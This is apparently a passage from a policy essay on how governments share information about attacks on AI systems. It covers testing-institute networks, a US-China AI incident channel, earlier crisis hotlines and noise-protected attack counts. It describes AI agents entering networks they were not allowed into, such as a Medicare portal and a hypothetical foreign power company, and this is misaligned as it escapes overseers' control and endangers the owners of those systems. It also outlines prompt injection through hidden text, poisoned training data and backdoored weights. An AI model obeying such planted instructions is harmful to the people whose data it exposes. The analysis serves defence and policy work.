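The arrangements above belong to cybersecurity agencies and armed forces. Governments also have technical institutes that test advanced AI models, and a network of these institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

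The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Its members exchange methods for testing models but do not run a feed of information about attacks.

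They met again in Seoul in 2026, around the time they completed their first joint guidance. According to UK AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how outside evaluators should choose tests, draw out what a model can do, keep logs and make results comparable. Singapore's institute published a separate piece on testing a whole AI system, not just its model. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding sensitive details, such as insights into jailbreaks, because these could help attackers and contaminate future tests.

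This work could still improve attack reports. If two governments define a successful prompt injection differently, they cannot compare their success rates. The network is a natural place to agree on a definition. An institute could also help its country's response team repeat an attack on other models.

It is more doubtful whether the network should exchange the attack reports themselves. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) examined what the British and American institutes should give the other members. She thought sharing would increase agreement about risks, build trust, and reduce duplicated work. She also warned that AI companies might stop cooperating if an institute spread their secrets, and that a leak could help rivals or criminals.

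Under her test, the institutes should share information by default if it contains no sensitive research or proprietary company information and if a leak could neither advance AI capabilities nor endanger national security. If either condition is not met, they should not share it with the whole network for now, though they might still tell a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

Thurnherr considers definitions of an AI incident and standards for testing suitable for sharing, but is unsure about detailed methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities. She puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies in the most restricted group, because a leak could expose the companies' weaknesses and make model theft more likely. She accepts that such reports would build trust and help other countries prepare for the misuse of a stolen model, and suggests that less detailed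 versions might be shared.

A simple inequality shows why less detail can change the answer. Let b be the harm that one more recipient could avoid by having the report, p the chance that this recipient leaks it, and L the harm from a leak. Sharing with that recipient is worthwhile if

b > pL.

Suppose sharing a report has a benefit b of 1 and a probability p of 2% of causing a loss L of 100. These numbers are made up, as Thurnherr gives none. The expected loss pL is 2, which is more than b, so the report should not go to that recipient. If removing the details that would help an attacker most halves b to 0.5 but cuts L to 10, pL falls to 0.2 and sharing is worthwhile. The inequality also leaves out who bears the harm. The recipient gets most of b, while the victim's country suffers most of L, so that country may refuse to share even when sharing would be better overall. It is more likely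 to agree if it expects useful reports in return, which is a reason for an arrangement to have fixed members.

Thurnherr calls her proposal tentative and says it will need frequent updates, since the network's membership and the institutes' legal powers may change. Her conclusion about incident reports looks stronger now than when she wrote it, because the network has since focused on measurement. A company whose model weights were stolen would have little reason to want ten testing institutes to know how the thief got in. A response team or intelligence partner that already handles secrets would be a better recipient for the report.

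### Which route suits which attack

Disclosure and standing arrangements differ in what starts them and where they end, as well as in what they carry.

| | Coordinated disclosure | Standing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone finds a vulnerability | A member sees an attack or learns of a threat |
| Content | The flaw, the affected versions and the fix | Indicators, methods, incidents, suspected attackers and sometimes flaws |
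| Audience | Those who can fix it, then everyone | Members, and others if the source agrees |
| Speed | Usually weeks or months until publication | Minutes for a feed; days or weeks if people must check or declassify the information |
| Trust needed | The fixers keep the embargo and do the work | Every member protects what it receives, indefinitely |
| End point | A fix and a public notice | None; individual indicators expire |

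An intrusion into the machines behind an AI system often calls for both a vulnerability report to the software's maker and an indicator feed shared with other possible targets. OpenAI was right to report the Artifactory flaw to the software's maker, because only the maker could repair it for everyone. The traces that the agents left at Hugging Face belonged in an indicator feed, so that other platforms could check their own systems for them whether or not they used Artifactory.

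A ministry that finds a prompt injection in a real document should first share it with the other members of a standing arrangement. They can search for the file and add an approval step the same day, whereas a complete fix for the model may never come. If the ministry also finds an ordinary bug, such as a document converter that passes the model hidden text that a clerk can't see, it should report that bug to the converter's maker through vulnerability disclosure.

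Disclosure with a short embargo suits a jailbreak that a researcher has found and that nobody seems to be using. Only the developers can change their models, and other governments have no attacker to look for. If criminals start using the jailbreak, governments would want the accounts and prompts that identify the group, and the developers would still need the method.

When public data has been poisoned, governments should first announce it publicly, because most of the people who downloaded the data don't belong to any sharing arrangement. A standing arrangement is useful for details that should stay private, such as the secret phrase that triggers the poisoned model's behaviour, or evidence of who planted the files.

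A government that finds a backdoor in downloadable weights should report it to a standing arrangement first if the publisher might have planted it, so that other governments can stop using the model before the publisher learns of the discovery. If the publisher appears to be a victim too, it can join the response once the governments have saved their evidence.

Vulnerability disclosure is poorly suited to hostile distillation, because each query uses the service roughly as the company sells it and there may be no flaw to fix. Indicators that help identify the fraudulent accounts are more useful. They should go first to other AI developers and cloud companies, because they can close accounts and a foreign ministry usually cannot. Governments could then pass the indicators to developers abroad. The State Department's cable about DeepSeek did not do this, at least in the published passages.

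When someone steals model weights, the vulnerability the thief used may need to be disclosed if it was in a common product. A full account of the theft should go to a small group of close allies, for the reasons Thurnherr gives. They would want to know which model was taken, what a criminal could do with it, and how to recognise a copy running on a server in their own country. Other governments could get a version that omits the company's security weaknesses.

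Information about markings that hide trucks from a targeting system should go to the fewest recipients, since there may never be a fix. An air force could share it with allies that have similar systems, through a secret channel and under originator control. It could include which cameras and model version it had tested, so that the allies could try the markings on their own trucks.

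## Warning a rival government of an AI incident

Governments share attack reports with allies and usually keep them from rivals, but sometimes a government has good reason to warn a rival quickly. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese engineers find an intruder using American network addresses in the machines that control a city's electricity. They can't tell whether it is a runaway test or the start of an attack, and their government may have to respond before anyone finds out which it is.

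Crisis notification means using an incident channel to warn another government of a dangerous event so that it doesn't misread what is happening. Routine reports are supposed to help the recipient defend itself, so they need hashes, model versions and test results. A crisis warning can work without these details. A message such as "That agent is ours, nobody ordered it into your network, and we are shutting it down" would be enough if it arrived within hours and reached someone who could influence the response.

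Rival governments can warn each other of an AI incident without trusting each other, since each only has to prefer that the other doesn't retaliate for an accident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that a notification system requires the two sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, but not to establish strategic trust first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the same newspaper that substantive AI talks would come only after the two sides had built trust. Both could be right, since Chen was thinking of harder subjects, such as distillation and AI weapons.

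### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the time, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol of best practices to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports. By September he had also proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

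During Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, he and Trump agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is super intelligence, the administration's name for AI), according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses almost the same wording but with "AI" instead of "SI". Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session promised "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

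The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI. The Chinese list of outcomes does not include this agreement, and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference looks harmless for now, but if Americans came to use "super intelligence" only for the most capable models, the two governments could disagree about whether an incident with a less capable agent should be raised through the channel.

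Neither text includes Bessent's condition that an incident should affect national security. The agreement is therefore broader than the American proposal, at least as written, and could cover anything either side calls an AI incident.

The Chinese statement also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It did not connect this memorandum to the AI channel, so it is unclear whether the militaries would use the memorandum or the channel to handle a collision caused by a military drone.

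Trump was cautious about going further. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he told reporters afterwards that he "would rather not integrate" because the United States was ahead. These remarks suggest that American officials would keep their messages short. They don't rule out a working channel, because a warning about an escaped agent would do little to reduce the American lead.

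Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrased him as wanting each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents "involving its models". He seems to have meant a model that causes trouble abroad, though the phrase could also cover a model that someone has attacked or stolen.

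Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The Chinese account called for closer coordination on AI safety risks but added no details about the channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one.

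Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control, without mentioning the armed forces (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work. Even a clear rule on human control would not settle what a government should tell its rival when an AI system malfunctions.

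By early December, neither government appeared to have published rules for the incident channel or announced that it was working. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the channel still lacks

An official who wanted to warn a rival government today would not know which incidents qualify, whom to contact or what to write. The official might not even have heard of the incident, because no company has a duty to report incidents to the channel for such warnings.

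In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do real damage to people or the economy, such as an AI accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

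These triggers would produce very different channels. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the break-in would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, since nobody lost money or medical care. Triolo's test seems better for preventing a misunderstanding, because the Chinese engineers at the power company need an explanation before the power goes out. But it could also produce a flood of warnings about agents that wandered into unimportant websites.

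Governments could limit the flood by sending reports of different incidents to different people. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. Technical staff could deal with an agent on a museum's website. Sisson also separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. That distinction is harder to apply in the first hours, when the recipient often doesn't know which it is facing.

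The public statements don't identify the contacts. Fudan University noted in May, citing Reuters, that the two countries were coordinating AI issues mainly through their trade negotiating teams, because those teams already talked frequently. This arrangement helps with planning a summit, but trade negotiators would probably be the wrong people to respond to an urgent technical warning. Triolo expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Sun's list of requirements includes designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents.

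Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The lack of such systems may be the largest gap. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, and a hotline between governments could not have carried a warning before then. American law does not generally require companies to report such an event, and it is unclear whether China's rules, which bind network operators, would require a Chinese laboratory to report that its agent had harmed a network abroad.

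### How earlier channels have worked

Governments have been building such channels since the Cold War, and four earlier agreements show different ways to fill in the missing details.

| Agreement | What triggers a message | What the message contains | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington line, 1963 | A leader decides that the situation is urgent | Free text | Leaders used it in several crises, including the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 |
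| US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | Ships or aircraft come close, plan dangerous manoeuvres or have an incident | Standard signals, advance notices and reports through naval attachés | Dangerous encounters became less common but continued |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, 1986 | A radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety in another state | Time, place, nature and probable cause of the accident; size of the release; protective measures | Mixed: Japan informed the UN's nuclear agency about Fukushima in 2011, but no state admitted to a release in 2017 |
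| US–China cyber hotline, 2015 | A request for help with malicious cyber activity runs into difficulty | Discussion of the request between officials | Little public evidence of use |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, which gave each side an exact text and time to think. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship off Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Without the message, Moscow might have thought the United States was joining the war.

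Johnson didn't need a definition of an "incident" to send that message, because his navy had told him about the Liberty. An AI channel has more need of one, because an AI company that finds one of its agents in a foreign network has to decide whether to tell anybody. A written rule for when to report would help it decide.

The agreement on incidents at sea works at a lower level. It forbids ships to simulate attacks on each other, and it had naval officers meet every year to review what had gone wrong. These meetings mattered because officers took up a captain's dangerous turn before it became a matter for presidents. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations, such as when Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy want Washington and Beijing to form "a habit of talking" in advance (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and regular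 meetings of this kind would be one way to do it.

States adopted the nuclear convention five months after the Chernobyl explosion, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged only after Swedish monitors detected the radioactivity. Its trigger is the most useful one for AI because the duty to notify depends on what may happen in another country, so governments don't first have to settle who was to blame. An AI version could require a warning whenever an AI system run from one country has entered, or is likely to enter, an important computer network in the other.

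The comparison with nuclear accidents is imperfect, because radiation sets off detectors abroad and a government that hides an accident will probably be found out, while an AI agent that copies some files and leaves may never be noticed. Governments may also deny an accident that others have detected. In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe measured radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source.

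The 2015 cyber hotline, like the AI channel, was between the United States and China. It came out of an earlier visit by Xi, when he and President Obama agreed to "constructively manage our differences" (The White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). The hotline was designed for problems with requests that police and cybersecurity officials were already exchanging, not for the first hour of a crisis, so it depended on routine cooperation.

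China has often declined to talk when communication was most needed. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, according to The Straits Times. Beijing suspended several channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and some military talks resumed only after a summit the following year (Axios' *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications* (2023)). In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary.

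Beijing has treated contact as something it can withdraw in protest. This is a reason to doubt Triolo's view that an AI incident channel could stay useful during periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information in it, since secrecy would not stop Beijing from withdrawing. A written system would help a little, because it can deliver a warning even if nobody picks up the telephone. Governments would also be less tempted to cancel weekly test messages between technical staff than a meeting of ministers.

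### Accidents with autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a separate agreement for military systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They modeled it on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. If an American and a Chinese uncrewed ship met in the South China Sea and one turned sharply and hit the other, neither navy could easily tell whether the turn was a fault, a programmed response or an order. If the ships had crews, the two captains could have talked by radio.

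An agreement on autonomous incidents would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near one another, and for how the two sides communicate when something goes wrong. Horowitz and Scharre also considered marking autonomous vehicles so that others can recognise them, and keeping these vehicles out of certain areas. These measures could prevent some accidents, whereas governments can only use a hotline to explain them afterwards.

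Crewed ships already follow public rules on who gives way, and a navy could agree to similar rules for its uncrewed ships without revealing how they choose targets. A navy might object that an opponent could exploit published reactions, for example by herding a ship that always turns right when something approaches. It would be harder to stop a government from ramming a ship on purpose and blaming the software. Recorded commands could show what happened, but few navies would hand them over.

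The agreement would do little about a laboratory's AI agent, which has no hull to mark and can reach a network anywhere. The two governments would still need the incident channel for such agents. The channel's usefulness depends on the message, and three possible examples illustrate its limits.

### "Our agent has entered your network"

A warning about an AI incident is the message best suited to the channel, because the recipient urgently needs the information and both governments are safer once the recipient has it. The Straits Times reported that the researcher Christopher LaRoche had discussed such a case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

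The warning should identify the network, the time of entry and the addresses the agent used. It should also state whether the agent is still running, what the sender is doing to stop it, and whom the recipient's engineers can call. The sender can leave out the model's name and how the laboratory trained it.

The best objection to warning a rival is that a spy service could send a false warning. It could break in on purpose and, once caught, blame a runaway AI agent. The rival would know this and might ignore every warning.

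Some simple arithmetic shows how much a warning could still achieve. Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in a network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Washington to send a warning after 80% of accidents, but also after 20% of attacks, as a cover story. When a warning arrives, the probability of an attack falls from 50% to 20%, because

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2.

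Now suppose the warning also lists every password the agent took and every machine it reached. A real spy would lose all that access by sending the list, so the officials might expect such a message after only 2% of attacks. The probability of an attack then falls to about 2% (0.02 / 0.82). All these figures are invented, but they show why details matter more than assurances. The recipient can also check the list against its own logs. None of this requires trusting the sender, and the recipient can still remove the agent and demand compensation.

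By the same arithmetic, with the original assumptions, the probability of an attack rises to 80% if no warning comes. An American government that had promised to send warnings, but had not heard about the accident from the company responsible, would look guilty. A warning channel could therefore make a misunderstanding more likely if companies do not report accidents to their own government. The rival government should at least be able to use the channel to ask "Is this yours?" before drawing a conclusion.

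### "Someone is attacking both our models"

Suppose a criminal gang plants hidden instructions in web pages to make AI assistants reveal passwords. It attacks American assistants from rented servers in China and Chinese assistants from rented servers in the United States. Each government sees an attack coming from the other's territory. If one government told the other that both were victims, it could prevent an accusation, and each could then shut down the servers in its own country.

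The two countries have some common interest in warning each other. Bessent's original aim was to keep advanced models from non-state actors, and Sun's argument about shared vulnerabilities applies directly. American organisations such as Hugging Face also use Chinese models with downloadable weights, so a flaw in one of those models can hurt both countries.

The strongest objection is that the warning could teach a rival how to attack. When sharing with an ally, a government can weigh the benefit against the probability of a leak multiplied by the harm it would cause. With a rival, that probability is close to 1, because telling the rival is itself the leak. The sender should include a working attack prompt only if the benefit exceeds the full harm from a leak, which will be rare. It could instead send the addresses of the servers and the times of the attacks. That would help the rival's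 defences less, but would be enough to correct a false impression about who was responsible.

It may also be unclear whether the attacker is a third party. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times. China called the accusation groundless. If American officials suspected that Beijing was protecting the attacker, a warning might only prompt the attacker to change servers.

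The incident channel may suit this message, but only when each government might otherwise blame the other. If both already know that criminals are responsible, their national response teams can exchange addresses through ordinary contacts, or one of them can publish a warning that protects other countries too. Using the incident channel for every shared criminal threat would make urgent messages easier to overlook.

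### "Your attack on our military AI succeeded"

Suppose an armed force discovers that a rival has corrupted the training images for the force's targeting software, and that the software now ignores a certain type of truck. Warning the rival would reveal that the attack worked, which the rival may not know because it cannot see what the software detects. The warning would not correct a misunderstanding, because the rival knows that it attacked on purpose.

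The victim would usually do better to repair the software quietly. If it wants the rival to stop, it can complain about the attempt without revealing whether it did any damage. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a line between the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. A government could send a similar warning about tampering with military AI.

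The best argument for warning the rival is that it could prevent an accidental war. If the rival had tampered with software that looks for missile launches, the software might report an attack that wasn't happening. The rival would then have as much reason as the victim to want the fault known. But before sending a warning, the victim can stop using the software and have people check the radar data. Admitting that its warning system doesn't work could also be dangerous, because the rival might see a chance to strike first.

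In an emergency, false alarms could still have put the victim's forces on alert already, and the rival could see them moving. The victim would then need to explain itself within minutes and should send the message straight to the rival country's leader. Even then, it would only have to explain that the alarm was false and that its forces were standing down, and could leave out what had caused the alarm.

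## Publishing attack counts without exposing defences

Governments and companies publish attack counts, which give the number of attacks over a period without the details of each. They do this even though anyone can read the counts, including the attackers, whereas a government that warns a rival or reports to an ally chooses who receives the message.

A count is a statement such as "We recorded 40 attempts last year to plant instructions in suppliers' documents". The hash of the packing list that redirected the generator parts is an indicator, and white text on a white background is a method, which anyone could copy. A count seems the safest of the three to publish because it can't be used to carry out an attack, but an attacker who knows how many attempts he made can sometimes use it to work out how good the defences are.

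### Who needs the numbers

A ministry deciding whether to hire more people to check suppliers' documents needs to know whether attacks are becoming more common. An insurer needs at least a rough idea of how often prompt injection happens to price a policy against it. Researchers want figures from before and after a new defence was introduced, and a parliament that paid for the defence will want to know whether it helped.

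Most of these readers can manage with old, broad figures. Someone setting next year's budget, for example, doesn't need to know about last week's attacks. Attackers gain most from recent, narrow figures, so there is some room to publish numbers that help the public more than they help attackers. Insurers are harder to accommodate because they would like figures broken down by industry and type of system.

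### Why a raw count misleads

A published count depends on how many attacks there were, how many the defenders noticed, and how many of those reached the statistics:

count = attempts × detection rate × reporting rate.

The detection rate is the share of attempts that the defender notices. The reporting rate is the share of noticed attempts that somebody passes on to whoever publishes the figure. Here are two imaginary countries:

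| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 60% |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 80% |
| Published count | 100 | 240 |
| Attempts nobody noticed | 800 | 200 |

Country B suffers half as many attacks as Country A but publicly reports more than twice as many. A newspaper comparing the published counts would probably conclude that B had the worse problem.

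Suppose Country A detects 20% of 500 attempted attacks and publishes a count of 100. If it then buys better monitoring and its detection rate rises to 40%, the next count is 200, so attacks seem to have doubled although the number of attempts hasn't changed. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If attempts rose to 750 while attackers became stealthier and the detection rate fell to 13%, the count would be about 98, and Country A would think nothing had changed.

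A real example is the platform CISA runs for outsiders to report vulnerabilities in federal agencies' systems. Reports rose markedly in 2023, partly because eleven more agency programmes had joined, CISA said, according to The Record. The platform received 7,058 submissions that year, of which 1,094 were valid. The total was more than six times the number of valid reports, and even the valid count doesn't show whether the agencies had become less secure.

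A government can estimate its detection and reporting rates by staging attacks. If it secretly sends its ministries 100 harmless test documents and 30 of them turn up in the statistics, then about 30% of real attacks of that kind probably do too. A count of 300 would then suggest roughly 1,000 attempts. This estimate of attempts will be too low if real attackers use methods that the testers haven't thought of.

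Readers need the 30% detection rate to interpret the count, but it would be even more useful to an attacker. The government could publish only its estimate of 1,000 attempts and withhold both the 300 and the 30%. The estimate would be a better guide to the trend than the raw count, but it could still reveal something about the defences. If an attacker knew that he alone had made 1,000 attempts and read an estimate of 500, he could tell that the defenders caught his attacks half as often as they caught their own test attacks.

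### What an attacker can work out

Suppose an attacker sends 100 malicious documents to a ministry in a month, and the ministry then announces that it detected 40 attacks. If nobody else attacked the ministry and it reports everything it detects, 60 of the documents went undetected.

He may not have known this. When generator parts arrive at his false address, he knows that the attack worked but not whether a clerk noticed afterwards and called the police. Someone who has poisoned a dataset or is slowly copying a model's weights has even more reason to wonder whether to carry on.

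An attacker can also use the counts to compare methods. He might hide his instructions in white text in January and in an image's description in February. If the ministry reports 70 detections for January and 10 for February, he knows to use image descriptions in March. A published zero would be the worst result for the ministry, because he would learn that the ministry had noticed none of his attempts.

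The inference fails if the ministry's figure is published only as part of a larger total. Suppose several countries publish only their combined count, which is 1,040. The attacker expects about 1,000 detections from the other countries, but his guess could easily be wrong by 100. Subtracting gives him 40 detections of his own attacks, give or take 100, so he learns almost nothing, because he already knew the number was between 0 and 100. If his errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, a total of 1,040 is 92% as likely if the ministry caught none of his documents as if it caught 40, and 84% as likely if it caught all 100.

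Pooling works only while the attacker knows little about the rest of the pool. If the other countries publish their own totals, he can subtract them exactly from the pooled figure. If their combined total hardly changes from month to month, he might guess it to within 5 instead of 100. A bigger campaign also stands out more, since 4,000 detections in a total of 5,000 would be obvious. If he repeats his 100 attempts every month for 25 months, averaging cuts his uncertainty from 100 to 20, provided the other countries' numbers vary independently from month to month around a level he knows.

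### Delay, bands and noise

The simplest protection is to publish the figures late. If a ministry has replaced its filters since the attacks, attackers can't use last year's detection rate to judge the new ones. But delay does little for an air force whose image classifier has a flaw that nobody knows how to repair, because an old figure would still describe its current defences. Delay also means that a parliament may vote on a budget before it learns of a new kind of attack.

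A government can also publish a band instead of a number. Our attacker could still work out from "between 25 and 49 attacks" that 51 to 75 of his documents got through, so a narrow band is nearly as revealing as the exact figure. A wide band such as "fewer than 100" would have been almost useless to him, but readers could not tell 10 attacks from 90. An attacker who knows that the true figure is close to the edge of a band, such as 100, can also add a few attempts and see whether the published band changes.

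A government can pool its own attack counts by publishing them in broad categories. A single figure for "attacks on AI systems" combines prompt injection, data poisoning and stolen model weights, so it is harder to connect with one campaign. But if prompt injection doubles in a year when data poisoning falls, researchers won't see the increase.

Random noise protects the count even when the attacker knows everything about the other attacks in it. Statisticians call the most common version differential privacy. The publisher adds a random number, positive or negative, to the true count and releases only the result. It sets the strength of the protection with a number called epsilon (ε), where smaller means stronger. Including or excluding a particular set of events can change the probability of any given published result by a factor of at most e^ε.

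With ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65. If the attacker initially thinks it equally likely that the ministry counted all 100 of his attempts or none of them, no published figure can make him more than about 62% sure of either (1.65 / 2.65).

The random number usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. Its width depends on how many events the publisher wants to hide. To hide k events, the distribution needs a scale of k/ε and therefore a standard deviation of √2 × k/ε. For a true count of 1,040 and ε = 0.5, this gives:

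| Events to hide | Standard deviation of the noise | Published figure, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 1,034 to 1,046 |
| 10 | about 28 | 980 to 1,100 |
| 100 | about 283 | 441 to 1,639 |

Hiding one event leaves the published count almost as useful to readers, and it is the right aim if the worry is that someone might recognise a single victim. But if the ministry added noise of 3 to its count of 40, the attacker who made 100 attempts could still work out that about 60 documents got through.

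Hiding an attacker's whole campaign takes a lot of random noise. If attacks rose from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year, the noise would make the published figures show a fall about 28% of the time. The ministry could not add this much noise to its own figures, because a true count of 40 would come out negative about four times in ten. In a pool of 50,000 attacks, however, the same noise would usually change the total by about 1% or less. Noise therefore works best when a trusted body adds up the national figures first and then adds the noise to the total.

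The protection also weakens with each release. If a government published the same count several times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the results and recover the original. If the attacker sends 100 documents every month and the government publishes twelve monthly figures, each with ε = 0.5, the values of ε add up to 6. The factor of 1.65 becomes about 400, which offers very little protection. One annual figure is safer if the noise is large enough to hide a year's attacks.

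### When disclosure helps security

These remedies assume that some information should be kept secret. Computer security specialists often say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain when each saying is right by sorting disclosures according to how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

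| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Swire attributed the split between soldiers and programmers to repetition. A hidden trap works well against the first soldier who walks into it, but badly against an attacker who can easily try again thousands of times and learn from every failure, as attackers usually can with firewalls, encryption and mass-market software. He also thought that disclosure does more good when there are many defenders, nobody can inform them without also informing the attackers, and nobody can order them to install a fix. An army, by contrast, knows who its defenders are and can give them orders.

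The attacks in earlier sections fall into different categories. A commercial chatbot is like mass-market software, because anyone with an account can test prompts on it repeatedly. Markings that hide a truck from a targeting system belong in the military category, because the enemy may get few chances to test them. A working prompt injection helps both attackers and defenders, so it belongs in an information-sharing arrangement.

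A monthly count for a single ministry helps the attacker who ran the experiment in January and February but does not help other defenders block him, so on Swire's model it should stay secret. An annual total for many countries does not help attackers or defenders much, so there is no strong security reason to publish or withhold it. The case for publishing it therefore rests on accountability.

Swire's draft drew quick criticism on security mailing lists. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected the draft's claim that there is no necessary difference between physical and computer security. He pointed out that you would notice if someone stole your chair, but you may not know whether someone hacked you today. This seems right, and it is why a detection rate is worth hiding.

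Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that disclosure need not cover every detail. This objection is less damaging, because one can apply the model separately to the count, the indicator and the method. Fitzgerald (2004) agreed that secrecy and disclosure are both sometimes appropriate but thought Swire had oversimplified both sides.

A friendlier review, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure*, called the model "semi-mathematical" because its variables, including how much an attacker learns from each attack, are only high or low. For counts, at least, what an attacker learns can be measured more precisely, since a published figure can be exactly 40 or 40 give or take 100.

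### Why AI may differ from software

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argued that people had been too quick to apply the lessons of software security to AI. In February 2019 OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT‑2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on that field, replying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

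Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge themselves or couldn't use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Publishing helps defenders if a good fix exists and is easy to distribute.

Software does well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and computers install it automatically. Misuse of AI is often harder to stop because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software patch cannot fix.

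Detecting the misuse may not solve the problem either, because an attacker can train a system to evade the detector. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered its articles through their detector. The articles that got through were harder to detect from then on, unless the researchers retrained the detector on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

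Attack counts do badly on the attackers' side of this test because publishing them can help more than just attackers of middling ability. Anyone can read a number, and even a highly skilled attacker may have no other way to find out whether the defenders noticed the attack.

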